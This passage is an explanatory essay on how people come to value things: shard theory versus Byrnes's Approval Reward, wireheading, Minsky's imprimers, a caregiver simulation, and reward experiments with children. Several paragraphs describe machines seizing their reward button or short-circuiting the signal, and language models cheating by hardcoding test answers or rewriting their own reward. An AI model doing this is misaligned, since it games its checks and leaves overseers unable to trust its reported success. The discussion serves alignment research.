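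Byrnes answers Turner by arguing that innate circuits can reach learned concepts through predictors. Suppose genes build one circuit that detects food in the mouth and another that learns to predict when the first will fire. The predictor receives signals from everything the person has learned about the world. At first it responds only to obvious cues, such as the smell of dinner. Years later, the description of a dish on a menu makes the person's mouth water, although no gene encodes anything about menus. Similarly, a predictor that starts from an innate response to faces or voices could come to respond to the thought of a friend.

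A defender of shard theory objected that the predictor passes on only a score. It makes the mouth water at both a menu and a cooking smell, but the score does not show which one caused the response. An innate reward for honesty would be hard to build this way, because no taste or sound marks lies reliably enough to train the predictor. Another participant agreed about lying but thought evolution might have produced similar behaviour by rewarding something easier to detect, perhaps cooperation.

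The disagreement is narrower than it looks. One critic remarked that people may disagree about whether the same method is roundabout or specifies the thing directly. On either view, people have to learn what honesty is before they can value it. But Byrnes's version allows a thought to set off an innate reward even when nothing rewarding has happened in the world. This is central to his later proposal of Approval Reward, an innate reward that fires when people imagine others being pleased with them.

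Turner has become less sure of his argument. In 2022 he put the chance that genes can reach several mental events of this kind at less than 4%. He raised it to 30% in 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a technique for choosing which parts of an artificial network learn which things. He says it now seems possible that genes do something similar, but he doesn't claim that they do.

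### Why knowing about cocaine doesn't make people want it

A commenter on Byrnes's *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) raised the opposite worry that same year. The commenter imagined a machine that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. A very stupid machine would enjoy videos of the button, and a cleverer one would want someone to press the real button. An even cleverer one would notice the wire behind the wall that carries the signal and want to short-circuit it, which alignment researchers call wireheading. On this argument, a learner that has only its own rewards to go on comes closer to wanting the signal itself as it gets smarter.

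Byrnes replied that a learner judges a plan by the values it has now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who has never taken cocaine gives the idea of taking it a value of −8, mostly because it brings to mind addiction and ruined health. The drug would produce a signal of 100, and the learning rate is 0.2. Reading a textbook about cocaine produces no such signal, so the value stays at −8 and the person declines. A single dose would raise it to −8 + 0.2 × (100 − (−8)) = 13.6, and the person would then want more. Byrnes therefore agrees that wireheading is a trap, but he thinks a learner is caught only after trying it. The machine that loves its button could see short-circuiting the wire as a plan to wreck the best thing in the world and make itself stop caring.

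This reply works only if people judge plans by values they have already learned. A planner that instead chose the plan with the largest predicted total signal would want the drug as soon as it understood that the drug would give a signal of 100. Several critics of Turner made this point about machines, and in 2023 he limited his argument to learning methods that don't plan with a model of the world, though he expected the main lessons to carry over. Byrnes accepts that people do plan, but doubts that brains add up future rewards in the way the objection requires.

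The rat experiments give him some support, since some rats would not press a lever for a sound they connected with pellets. But the rats that worked for the banana sound suggest that brains use both methods. Even those rats may have been predicting pellets rather than a signal in their own brains.

The commenter drew a different lesson from the refusal of cocaine, arguing that if people don't want to wirehead, then reward within a single life can't fully explain them, and our concern for the real world must come from evolution or from other people. Byrnes believes that reward learning does explain people, and concludes that it doesn't make them want cocaine. Both accounts predict that many people who haven't tried the drug will refuse it and that some who try it will crave it, so these observations don't show which account is right. The refusals are still evidence against the simplest view,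 that anyone who understands a reward will pursue it.

The commenter also imagined a world in which nobody could learn from reward because every mistake is fatal. Byrnes answered that evolution often works through reward. Falls killed some of our potential ancestors, so people have an innate fear of heights, and each person learns from that fear how to stay away from cliffs.

Byrnes's reply may only weakly support the idea that people keep valuing things after the reward stops. To explain why the machine wouldn't be content with videos of its button, he describes a woman who has always loved jazz. She becomes depressed, puts on a record, gets nothing from it, and probably won't bother to try again. If a love of jazz depends this much on continuing reward, it is more like a rat's interest in a light than the retired sailor's longing for the sea. But depression dulls people's interest in most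 things, so the example doesn't show how quickly a healthy person would stop wanting something that was no longer rewarding.

### The mathematician's pill

The same commenter asked about a mathematician who is offered a drug that would make her feel as if she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. She would probably refuse. Byrnes thinks she wants the proof because it would satisfy her curiosity and win her admiration, both of which he regards as innate rewards. He then varied the offer, and the table shows how three mathematicians, each with a single motive, would be expected to answer.

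| Offer | She wants to prove this theorem | She wants insight and admiration | She wants the good feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great insight and admiration, but no proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Refuses if it costs her the proof | Accepts | Accepts |
| A false memory of the proof | Refuses | Refuses if she wants them to be real | Accepts if remembering feels good |
| A drug that gives the same good feeling | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
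| Someone else's solution, with full credit for it | Refuses | Tempted by the admiration | Accepts if the credit feels good |

Byrnes expects the mathematician to accept the first offer gladly, assuming she will solve some other important problem, but to turn down the false memory and the drug. He thinks at least some people would take credit for a solution they had been told in secret. Others wouldn't, and he attributes this to social instincts that respond to what a person is thinking, so that admiration won under false pretences doesn't feel rewarding.

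The false memory and the drug do little to distinguish Byrnes's view from Pope and Turner's, because a mathematician would refuse both whether she cares about theorems or about real insight. She might also refuse the false memory out of prudence, since her colleagues would ask to see the proof. The offer of a different success is more informative. If years of reward have made her care about this particular problem, as shard theory suggests, she should hesitate to swap it for another. Byrnes predicts that she'll sign up at once, which treats the theorem as a means. That prediction fits a little awkwardly with his view that learners come to want the things that have preceded reward, since for a mathematician those things include work on the problem.

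Nobody has made these offers to real mathematicians, and people are often poor judges of what they would do. A fair test would also need someone who had worked on the problem for years, because a student who read about it last week has had little time to become attached to it.

In the commenter's next example, a person chooses between a button that makes a rabbit vanish painlessly and one that makes it vanish in agony, then takes a pill that erases the memory. Most people would surely choose the first button, although they'd feel the same afterwards either way. Byrnes says this is because the idea of the rabbit's pain seems bad to them when they choose, and predicting one's own feelings is only one of many ways an idea can come to seem good or bad.

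This example rules out the view that people choose only by comparing how they'll feel later. The person wants the rabbit not to suffer, just as a hungry person wants lunch even though a pang in the stomach prompts the want. A sceptic could still say that the person presses the first button to escape an unpleasant thought, but that describes how the choice comes about rather than what the person wants. The example doesn't show whether people learned this concern for rabbits or were born with some of it.

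### The revolutionary who won't talk

Another commenter described a captured Communist revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. The commenter suggested that if people pursued reward, he would talk to stop the pain. Instead, the commenter proposed, evolution has built part of the mind to pursue states of the world rather than rewards. On this view, social pressure, other rewards and reasoning determine which states a person pursues, and these goals sometimes become hard to change.

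Byrnes replied that the revolutionary can seek reward and still keep the secret, because silence can satisfy his drive to feel liked and admired, and that reward may outweigh the pain. Byrnes therefore expects some prisoners to break and others to hold out.

That is a fair answer to the commenter's argument, but it makes the case almost useless as a test. Both accounts are compatible with silence and with confession, since on the commenter's account a prisoner who talks may never have had a fixed value. A better test would be a prisoner who expects his comrades to believe he betrayed them whatever he does. He should stay silent if protecting the movement has become a fixed goal for him, and be more likely to talk if he depends on admiration. But even his silence wouldn't refute Byrnes's theory, which allows that he might draw enough comfort from imagining what his comrades would think if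 they knew the truth.

His endurance also raises a question about how long cached values last. In the cell, he is in pain every hour and receives no real admiration. If his loyalty were only a cached value, it should fade, as a rat's interest fades in a light that no longer brings food. It would last longer if the thought of his comrades kept producing reward, as Byrnes's predictors allow, or if some values do become fixed.

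### Values that arrive through language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks reward plays a smaller role. He agrees with Pope and Turner that it leaves people with habits that needn't fit together. But he thinks innate rewards give little guidance once someone is fed, warm and safe, as most people in rich countries are. People then take their goals from their picture of the world, much of which they have absorbed from other people's language. They associate words like "honesty" and "freedom" with other words, some attractive and some not, and use these words to plan what to do.

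This account explains why people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book, when nothing rewarding seems to have happened. Such changes are awkward for shard theory. One writer sympathetic to the theory was unsure how to explain them and wondered whether to deny that people can uproot a value just by thinking.

Understanding a value isn't the same as having it, which is a difficulty for Millidge's account. An atheist may know exactly what believers mean by "sacred" and still reject it. Millidge, who describes his account as speculative, says that links to innate rewards and the copying of socially approved behaviour connect such concepts to action. This is reasonable, but it brings back reward, approval and imitation as rival explanations of why one person takes up a value and another only understands it.

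The philosopher de Font Reaulx offered another answer in a 2026 talk about what he called "the puzzle of reward". Whatever plays the part of reward in people must be simple enough for innate signals to convey, but it is also supposed to be what people are ultimately trying to achieve, and it is hard to find anything that is both. He proposes to separate the two roles by treating the signals as evidence of how much basic value something has, and the value itself as what the mind aims at. Similarly, someone who wants a warm house uses a thermometer but gains nothing by holding a match under it. This would explain why the mathematician refuses the drug, since the drug would give her false evidence. De Font Reaulx himself raises the objection that he still has to explain what basic value is.

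### From people to trained machines

Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced Pope as a leading researcher behind an approach that focuses on what AI training and human learning have in common. Turner inferred from his view of people that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and ask what habits of thought each reward builds. Byrnes expects a machine that learns almost entirely from reward to want whatever has come before its rewards, and to seize the button if it can. He knows of no reward that would make a superintelligent machine of this kind safe, but he thinks one probably exists because some people are both decent and ambitious. The commenter who raised the wire concluded that designers would have to build in a concern for the world or have the machine copy it from someone.

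By 2025 Turner could compare his predictions with the behaviour of language models, which learn from large amounts of text before anyone rewards them. These models often cheat, such as by writing the answers a test expects into a program that should calculate them. Turner counts this as exploiting a badly specified task rather than wanting the score. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward, the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Still, he now thinks score-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has already learned about reward from text and training can reinforce thoughts about it. A model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing well, so he proposes testing whether models would rather raise their score without doing the task or finish the task without raising their score. Byrnes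 considers language models a poor guide to the machines he has in mind, because language models get most of their behaviour from text.

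## How could other people's approval become an inner standard?

Parents praise and scold their children for years, and many of those children later keep standards that nobody around them enforces. The captured revolutionary may have such a standard, or he may just be picturing what his comrades would think of him. Several theories try to explain how other people's approval could produce such a standard, but they disagree about whether the person then cares about the standard itself or still cares about approval.

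### Praise from someone the child loves

In *Part II. Attachments and Goals*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky (2005) imagined a girl called Carol making a pretend cake out of mud. When she tries to fill a cup with a fork, the mud slips through, but a spoon works, so she learns to use spoons. Then a stranger tells her off, and she runs to find her mother. She may avoid that spot in future, but she hasn't learned much about mud. Her mother scolds her for the mess, and Carol feels ashamed. Minsky thinks her mother's scolding changes her goal, whereas using the fork and spoon only taught her a method. She now feels she shouldn't have wanted to play with mud. Praise from her mother would have made her proud and keener to play with mud again.

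Minsky calls a person with this power over a child an "imprimer", after imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees. In an interview on the website Edge, he described his idea as a combination of imprinting and Freud's proposal that children take their values from the people they are attached to. An imprimer needn't be the person who feeds the child. Minsky cites the psychologist John Bowlby, who concluded that infants become attached mainly to people who respond to them quickly and intensely, and these can include other children. Minsky therefore advises parents choosing a school to look at its pupils' goals as well as its teachers.

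Minsky thinks evolution made children selective because a child whose goals any stranger could change would be easy to exploit. An imaginary student in the chapter objects that people enjoy compliments even from those they don't respect. Minsky grants this and says his mechanism can only be part of the explanation.

An older child can predict what her mother would say about something she has done or is thinking of doing. According to Minsky, this prediction can substitute for her mother's actual response when her mother is away, and people call it conscience. Later the child may gain some control over the process and begin to praise or blame herself. She could then replace her mother's values with others, although she may feel torn if most of the old ones remain.

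The story of Carol doesn't quite show that her goal has changed. She may like mud as much as ever and stay clean only to avoid making her mother angry. Suppose her mother later tells her that mud is good for children. If Carol was only avoiding a scolding, she should go straight back to making mud cakes. If she still finds the idea shameful, her mother's disapproval has given her a standard that no longer depends on what her mother thinks.

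Minsky also held that ordinary reward can teach only sub-goals, so he thought values needed a separate mechanism. The rats that kept working for a light after the food had gone bad make this doubtful, even if they were only relying on an outdated estimate of the light's value. A mother's smile may simply be a bigger reward than a stranger's. Minsky knew of no brain research that supported his mechanism. He cited evidence that infant monkeys still showed effects two years after a six-day separation from their mothers, but this shows that attachment matters to development in general, not that it sets goals. He described his ideas about imprimers as his own theories, which might be wrong.

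### Approval Reward

Byrnes adds one item to the list of innate rewards, but no special way of learning values. This item, which he calls Approval Reward, is the pleasure people feel when someone seems to have good feelings while thinking about them or dealing with them. When the feelings seem bad, people feel displeasure instead. The strength of the reaction depends on how far one's brain treats that person as a friend rather than an enemy, and on how much the encounter stirs the body, which roughly tracks how important the person is. Byrnes calls people who rate highly on both "friends and idols." He suspects that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger, are responsible, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them.

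A creature with such a reward would seek credit, avoid blame and want people to admire it. Some writers think prestige is the real aim of all this. But Byrnes thinks someone who brings a friend good news is usually looking forward to the friend's pleasure, and that the friend thinking more of them is incidental. He admits that the two descriptions predict much the same behaviour.

A thought can also trigger the reward, much as reading about a dish on a menu can make someone's mouth water. A person who has done something admirable can picture a friend's reaction and immediately feel a faint version of the pleasure that the friend's real approval would bring. Byrnes calls this self-administered reward pride. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person turned their attention to how they come across to others 10,000 times a day. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts,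 he gets an urge to reread it, and he now thinks this is because he is half imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

The figure of 10,000 is a guess. Byrnes also says that people often imagine an audience without noticing. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can then account for almost any good deed done in private.

It does fit the boy at the skate park. Byrnes remarks that 13-year-olds take their norms from 17-year-olds and ignore, or make a show of breaking, those of 40-year-olds. The boy gets a reward when the older boy nods at him, and a smaller one when he lands a trick alone in a car park and pictures the nod. Both rewards come within a second or so of the riding, so he comes to value riding itself.

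The Rescorla-Wagner formula shows why the smaller reward could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real nod is worth 10, an imagined one is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. After many rides in front of the older boy, riding has reached a value of 10 for the younger one. The older boy then moves away, leaving only imagined nods. Over the next three rides the value falls to 8.2, 6.76 and 5.61, but it eventually settles at 1, whereas the rat's interest in its light could fall to 0. Imagined nods could therefore sustain a want, as occasional wins may do for a chess player.

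This works only if imagined approval keeps motivating people, but a prediction that never comes true usually weakens. Byrnes compares the situation to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't calm people at once. He is confident that imagined disapproval restrains people for a while even when they are sure nobody will find out, but he also gives reasons to expect them to break the rule when they think they can get away with it.

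Byrnes has a general rule for telling whether the boy wants to skate or wants admiration. Either an immediate innate reward has long followed the activity and still does, or the person is consciously using the activity to get something else. The boy isn't thinking "this will make him admire me" as he pushes off, so by this rule he wants to skate for its own sake. But the desire will last only if the reward continues. If the older boy now calls skating childish, the younger one will picture a sneer instead of a nod, and he should lose interest unless something else rewards him.

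### Wants that feel like one's own

People hold themselves to some of their wants and make excuses for others. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire the outdoors and laugh at bookworms, this person will probably see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit that gets in the way. Among bookish friends, they would see walking as the bad habit. Psychologists call wants that people identify with "ego-syntonic" and wants that feel foreign to them "ego-dystonic".

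Byrnes thinks approval affects which wants people see as their own through the way they think about themselves. Thinking of oneself as a person with a bad knee, unlike just feeling the pain, involves a picture of oneself. Such pictures tend to include an idea of how one looks to others, so they feel good or bad partly according to what others admire. If a want seems good in such a picture, it feels like one's own, and the person will use willpower to act on it. They might take a pill to get rid of a want that seems bad.

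This explains more than a liking. The boy may one day get up at six in the rain to practise, although he would rather stay in bed, because he thinks of himself as a skater. As far as anyone can tell, a rat that likes a light doesn't hold itself to any such standard.

Some evolutionary psychologists instead explain the sorting by an evolved instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes considers implausible as neuroscience. He used to favour wishful thinking, in which people persuade themselves that they have the traits their friends admire. His case for the newer account comes mostly from introspection and everyday examples, and it would be hard to tell the three explanations apart by asking people about themselves.

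Identifying with a want also doesn't make someone value its object for its own sake. A person who loves the thought of being well read may buy a shelf of Russian novels and never open them. They want to be a certain kind of person, perhaps in the eyes of certain friends, and the novels are a means to that.

One of Byrnes's readers described herself as having almost no capacity for guilt, despite always being extremely sensitive to what people think of her. If guilt is largely imagined disapproval, that sensitivity should make her prone to it. Byrnes suggested that she may feel guilt without recognising it. She thought this was partly right, but also believed she had suppressed guilt and empathy over the years because they were exhausting. One person's self-description can't settle much. It would be worth finding out whether other people combine a strong wish for approval with little guilt,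 because they would be a problem for any theory in which conscience develops from that wish.

### Why punish someone for wearing the wrong jeans?

Another reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people with standards usually enforce them on others too. If people approve of honesty, being honest will win their approval, but punishing a liar will win it only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. They couldn't have learned to see it that way before anyone punished liars, so approval could keep enforcement going but not start it. Sympathy for victims might start it where a lie does harm, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

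Byrnes replied with a two-step account. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's campaign for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain starts to treat Beth a little less as a friend and more as an enemy, and Alice gets angry with her. This anger doesn't yet involve a norm, but everyone sees many quarrels like this and learns that people get angry with anyone who does something they think is bad.

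Once people have learned this, they can use anger to show what they favour. Suppose a girl admires an older friend who likes baggy jeans. If the girl mocks someone in skinny jeans, her friend will infer that she strongly favours baggy ones, and the girl enjoys the approval she expects. She may even work herself up into real anger, though Byrnes isn't sure this is necessary.

The reader found this plausible, but wanted to know more about how someone moves from friend to enemy. Byrnes had already said that he hadn't worked this out in detail, and the first step depends on it. The process may have begun more simply. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment from early in human history and so started the spread of norms, which it defines as mere regularities in behaviour. A frown can discourage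 someone from lying even if the person frowning isn't trying to uphold a rule. This would explain how standards spread before anyone meant to enforce them, but it leaves open why people later go out of their way to punish, sometimes to their own disadvantage.

On Byrnes's account, punishing is a way to show others where one stands, and punishers should lose interest if nobody they admire would care. This fits mockery of skinny jeans quite well, but it fits less well when someone reports a colleague's fraud and loses all their friends at work, unless they are thinking of people they admire elsewhere.

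### A caregiver who leaves

A learner that works only for approval ought to stop when the approval stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a computer simulation of this problem and of one possible solution. Their learner turns on the spot or steps forward in a five-by-five grid. One square is green, three blocks obstruct its path, and the layout changes at random each round. Each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the learner reaches the green square.

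A five-step trip therefore earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175, ignoring the learner's small discount on later rewards. Without the caregiver, the same trip earns −0.225, so the learner does better by staying where it is. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 6,000 rounds, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the green square.

They then added what they call an internal social reward model. This is a second neural network, separate from the one that chooses the learner's moves. While the caregiver is present, the learner stores the rewards it receives, and the new network learns to predict them from the situation and the action. It does this by reducing the average squared difference between its predictions and the real rewards. Most moves earn no social reward, so the training examples have to include enough moves that do. When the caregiver leaves, the predictions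 take over:

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

U is the learner's total reward on a step, R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the reward that the new network predicts. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. If the network predicts perfectly, the five-step trip is worth 0.175 again. In the simulations, learners with this network kept reaching the green square as often as learners whose caregiver had stayed.

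The learners could also cope with harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained them with one block in the way, then let them practise among five blocks with no caregiver. They did better than learners that had stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05). They did not do detectably worse than learners that still received the caregiver's rewards, though with only ten runs of each kind a modest gap could have gone unnoticed. The internal reward helps because the network only has to recognise success, while the rest of the learner works out a new route. Similarly, someone who knows what counts as honest can work out how to be honest in a job their parents had never heard of.

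In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached its goal. The second player couldn't do so until the learner moved a boulder out of the way. Learners with the internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left, while those without it stopped.

The method fails when the network is trained on too little data. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used a twelfth of the usual amount, the learner found loops that earned plenty of internal reward without ever reaching the green square, so its success fell as its internal reward rose. A child who has had only a little praise for studying might similarly come to value looking studious, and sit for hours over an open book. Each doubling of the social rewards used to train the network cut its error about tenfold. The researchers suggest that a child is ready for independence when a little more feedback would improve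 its values too little to be worth giving.

They also point out a weakness in how their caregiver gives rewards. It rewards the final result, but a real parent would be more likely to thank a child for moving the boulder. Their learner would then come to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone. To avoid this mistake, the learner would have to work out whether the praise was for an end or a means, which is the same difficulty Alice's assistant had with her vegetables.

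Reaching the green square does become an end in Rigoli's sense, because it now has a score of its own. The learner doesn't know that the caregiver exists, so if the caregiver changed their mind while away, the learner would carry on as before. Byrnes would expect such news to change a person's imagined audience, and with it the person's pride. On his account, Carol would go back to mud fairly soon after hearing that her mother now approves of it, whereas on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, she would keep away until her mother was there to praise her for it.

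When the caregiver returns in their model, P goes back to 1 and the internal reward switches off completely. Some adults behave a little like this when their parents visit, but few give up all their own standards. The internal reward also never fades in the caregiver's absence, because nothing retrains the network. The simulations therefore show that a lasting internal reward would be enough to maintain a standard. Only studies of real children, including experiments on praise, payment and discipline, can show whether people have such a reward.

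Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of the language model's answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns from that network's scores. These people have roughly the caregiver's role.

### Keeping other people predictable

People also feel bound by rules among strangers whose admiration they don't particularly want. A man who faced the back wall of a crowded lift would feel uncomfortable, even if he would never see the other passengers again. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, trace this feeling to uncertainty. The body uses energy to process information, and other people are easier to predict when we do what they expect. Someone who breaks a rule no longer knows what others will do next.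 According to Theriault and colleagues, people feel they ought to follow the rule because they anticipate this uncertainty.

Theriault and colleagues accept that people sometimes conform because they want others to think well of them, and they propose the sense of obligation as a further motive. The two motives could conflict. Suppose a woman thinks of giving an expensive watch to a colleague she barely knows. He might be delighted, so a wish for approval should make her want to give it. Yet she will probably hesitate, because she can't tell how he would react. Byrnes could reply that she hesitates because she is picturing his embarrassment. To distinguish the theories, one would need a case in which she is sure he'll be pleased but has no idea what he'll do in response.

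If this account is right, a standard is still a means, but to predictability rather than approval. That would explain why travellers quickly learn to greet people as the locals do and stop when they get home. The account less easily explains why an emigrant would keep strict dietary laws for forty years among neighbours who find them baffling. By now, eating what the neighbours eat would make her dealings with them more predictable. She may still want to meet the expectations of her family or of God, but then the theory has to explain why those expectations matter more to her than those of the people she sees every day.

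In *The epistemic value of conformity*, a comment on the theory, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) discuss a related weakness. They consider the motive fragile by nature because it is epistemic, meaning it concerns what a person knows or can predict. For example, if a bully always responds to defiance in the same way, his victim can predict him without obeying him, and should then feel no obligation to obey. That seems right for a bully, but a son may know exactly how his father will react to a lie and still feel that he ought to tell the truth.

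### Is there a separate motive for following norms?

Each of these theories explains the wish to keep a standard through something else, such as shame, imagined admiration or a dislike of uncertainty. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly asks whether people instead have a basic motive to follow the norms they have absorbed, just as they have a basic motive to eat.

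Kelly begins with a woman who loves to drive fast but keeps to the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or if she knows no police are around, she speeds up. Kelly calls this an incentivised norm. An internalised norm depends much less on rewards and penalties. It influences people without deliberation, so they often have to restrain the urge to comply if they want to break it. He also sets aside rules that people merely know about, as a historian knows the rules of ancient Sparta, and rules that they deliberately adopt, such as writing in a journal for half an hour a day. He thinks these resolutions probably rely on other parts of the mind.

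Several researchers whom Kelly quotes define an internalised norm as one that has become an end in itself. By that definition, people value every norm they internalise for its own sake, but people can fully accept a standard, such as flossing, without valuing it that way.

Kelly considers four possible sources for the motive to follow norms. The first is emotion, as when disgust makes people keep rules about purity. The second is a wider set of sources that also includes ordinary desires and young children's readiness to copy what they see. If the motive comes from such a set, people could have one reason for keeping a rule and another for punishing those who break it, which would ease the difficulty that Byrnes's reader raised. Approval Reward would fit into this set. The third possibility, which is simpler and closer to the view of Theriault and colleagues, is that the motive is built entirely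 from simple good and bad feelings. The fourth is that the motive is basic.

Kelly doesn't choose between them. To show that the motive is basic, researchers could look for it in other animals, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers did with curiosity. Kelly expects this to be harder for norms, because most researchers think only humans have the full set of abilities involved. If the motive instead evolved recently in humans, researchers might have to rule out the other sources one at a time, and someone could always propose another.

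Even a complete answer wouldn't settle whether people want to keep their standards for their own sake. Shame might be a man's entire motivation for being honest, and he might still want to tell the truth rather than just avoid shame. Suppose a pill would let him lie without feeling ashamed. He should welcome it if he only wants to avoid shame, but refuse it if he wants to be honest, since it would make him more likely to lie. But Byrnes would also expect many people to refuse, because they would picture what their friends would think of someone who took it.

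## Do rewards and discipline make children value an activity for itself?

Reward can make a rat work for a light, but it does not always make people keener on the activity that earned it. Psychologists began testing this around 1970, and in some experiments the reward made people less keen. Edward Deci, who later drew up the list of competence, autonomy and closeness with Richard Ryan, paid one group of students for solving puzzles and then stopped paying. Afterwards, these students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before they were paid, while students who were never paid showed no such drop.

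*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on Deci's experiment, explains that behaviourists attributed what people do to outside rewards and punishments, but play and exploration seem to happen without any. Deci's result suggested that an outside reward could also damage an existing interest.

### Prizes for drawing and cubes for helping

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1973, with children aged three to five who already liked drawing. Some drew to win a prize. Others drew without expecting one, and some of them got the same prize afterwards as a surprise. Later, when the children could choose whether to draw and no prize was offered, those who had drawn for a prize showed less interest in drawing than the rest. The surprise prizes had also come straight after drawing, so the loss of interest apparently depended on knowing about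 the prize beforehand.

Helping is closer to what people usually mean by a value than drawing is. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 36 German toddlers. A woman at a desk dropped a pen or a ball of paper and strained to reach it. With the first group, she held out a cube as she reached and said, "For this, you get a cube." Children who handed the object back got the cube, which worked a jingling machine. In the second group, she thanked and praised children who helped. In the third, she took the object and carried on. Once a child had helped five times, the cubes and praise stopped. Each child then had nine more chances to help, with a musical toy in the far corner as a distraction.

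The children who had got no response helped on 89% of these occasions and those who had got praise helped on 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had earned cubes helped on only 53%. The cubes hadn't increased helping while the children were receiving them, since all three groups had needed about six chances to help five times.

Each group had only twelve children, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The results also don't cover reluctant helpers, because Warneken and Tomasello excluded 18 children who clung to a parent or helped fewer than five times. Ten of the twelve children in the cube group still helped at least once without a reward, so for most of them helping hadn't become merely a way to get cubes.

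According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and even when the other person hasn't noticed that they need help. Preschool children and adults are more sensitive to an audience. Interest in praise therefore seems to grow later, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people first help for praise and then come to value helping for itself. Toddlers may have an innate wish to help, and as they get older they may also want to look generous. But toddlers may also help because joining in is fun, or because a pen on the floor looks out of place to them.

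Fabes and colleagues found in 1989 that rewards reduced later helping among schoolchildren aged 6 to 12, and *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extends the effect to sharing that requires the child to give something up. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated Warneken and Tomasello's helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is a weak test of the original result, because rewards made Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers help less often, but only two stopped completely.

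### Why would a reward make something less attractive?

The Rescorla-Wagner formula predicts the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping gives a toddler satisfaction worth 5, which the toddler has already learned to expect. A cube adds 5, and the learning rate is 0.2. Over five rewarded acts, the value of helping rises from 5 to 8.36. When the cubes stop, it falls to 7.69, 7.15 and 6.72 over the next three acts and continues towards 5. It never falls below 5, the value for a child who got no cubes, so the rewarded children should have helped at least as often as the others.

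Lepper's explanation is that people infer their own motives partly from their circumstances. A child who has drawn for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason, and so sees no reason to draw without one. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. A surprise prize does no harm because the child can't have been drawing to get it. But this seems like a lot of reasoning for a 20-month-old. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a toddler may simply start to see helping as a means to something better.

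Deci and Ryan emphasize control more. They think people need to feel that they act by choice, and that a promised reward can feel like pressure. Praise is less likely to feel that way, and it tells people they are doing well. This would explain why the cubes did harm and the praise didn't.

Disappointment could also explain the drop. A child who expects a cube and gets nothing suffers a small loss, which might push the value of helping below 5 for a while. If so, helping should recover as the expectation fades. Warneken and Tomasello report averages over the nine chances to help, so it is hard to tell whether helping was recovering by the end.

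Or perhaps the children in the cube group learned to help when they saw a cube, and took its absence to mean that the game was over. In that case they may have cared about helping as much as ever. The woman held out the cube before children helped, but gave praise only afterwards. The experiment therefore compared a reward announced beforehand with one that wasn't, as well as a material reward with a social one.

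A second test a week later, with a woman who had never handed out cubes, would help separate these explanations. By then the disappointment should have passed, and the child shouldn't expect the old game to apply to a new person. A child who had come to see helping as a way of earning things might still help less.

### How often do rewards do harm?

Researchers have argued for decades about how general the effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of about 100 studies. They concluded that rewards reduced interest only under very restricted conditions. Several critics objected, and Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that the objections didn't change the results and that the harmful conditions were easy to avoid.

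A 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan found much wider harm from rewards. Material rewards that people expected tended to reduce their interest, while praise tended to increase it. Cameron, Banko and Pierce answered with a new analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), whose subtitle calls these effects a myth. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied to a separate commentary by Cameron in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). They wrote that she had found no fault in their analysis and that her group's fourth and latest analysis seemed to repeat earlier errors.

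The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Cameron and colleagues also found that rewards can reduce interest in a task people already like, if the rewards are material, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people do. But they also included dull tasks, and rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on those. Deci's group had good reason to focus on interesting tasks, because it was asking whether rewards undermine an existing interest.

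Dull tasks are at least as important as interesting ones for understanding how people acquire new ends. Chess, prayer and careful workmanship may mean little to someone at first, as the light did to the rat. Pairing these activities with rewards could lead people to value them, even if rewards also spoil an interest that a child already has. But the experiments on dull tasks are only weak evidence that pairing has this effect. Someone who spends longer on a task shortly after earning money for it may hope to earn more, or may have got better at it and begun to enjoy it.

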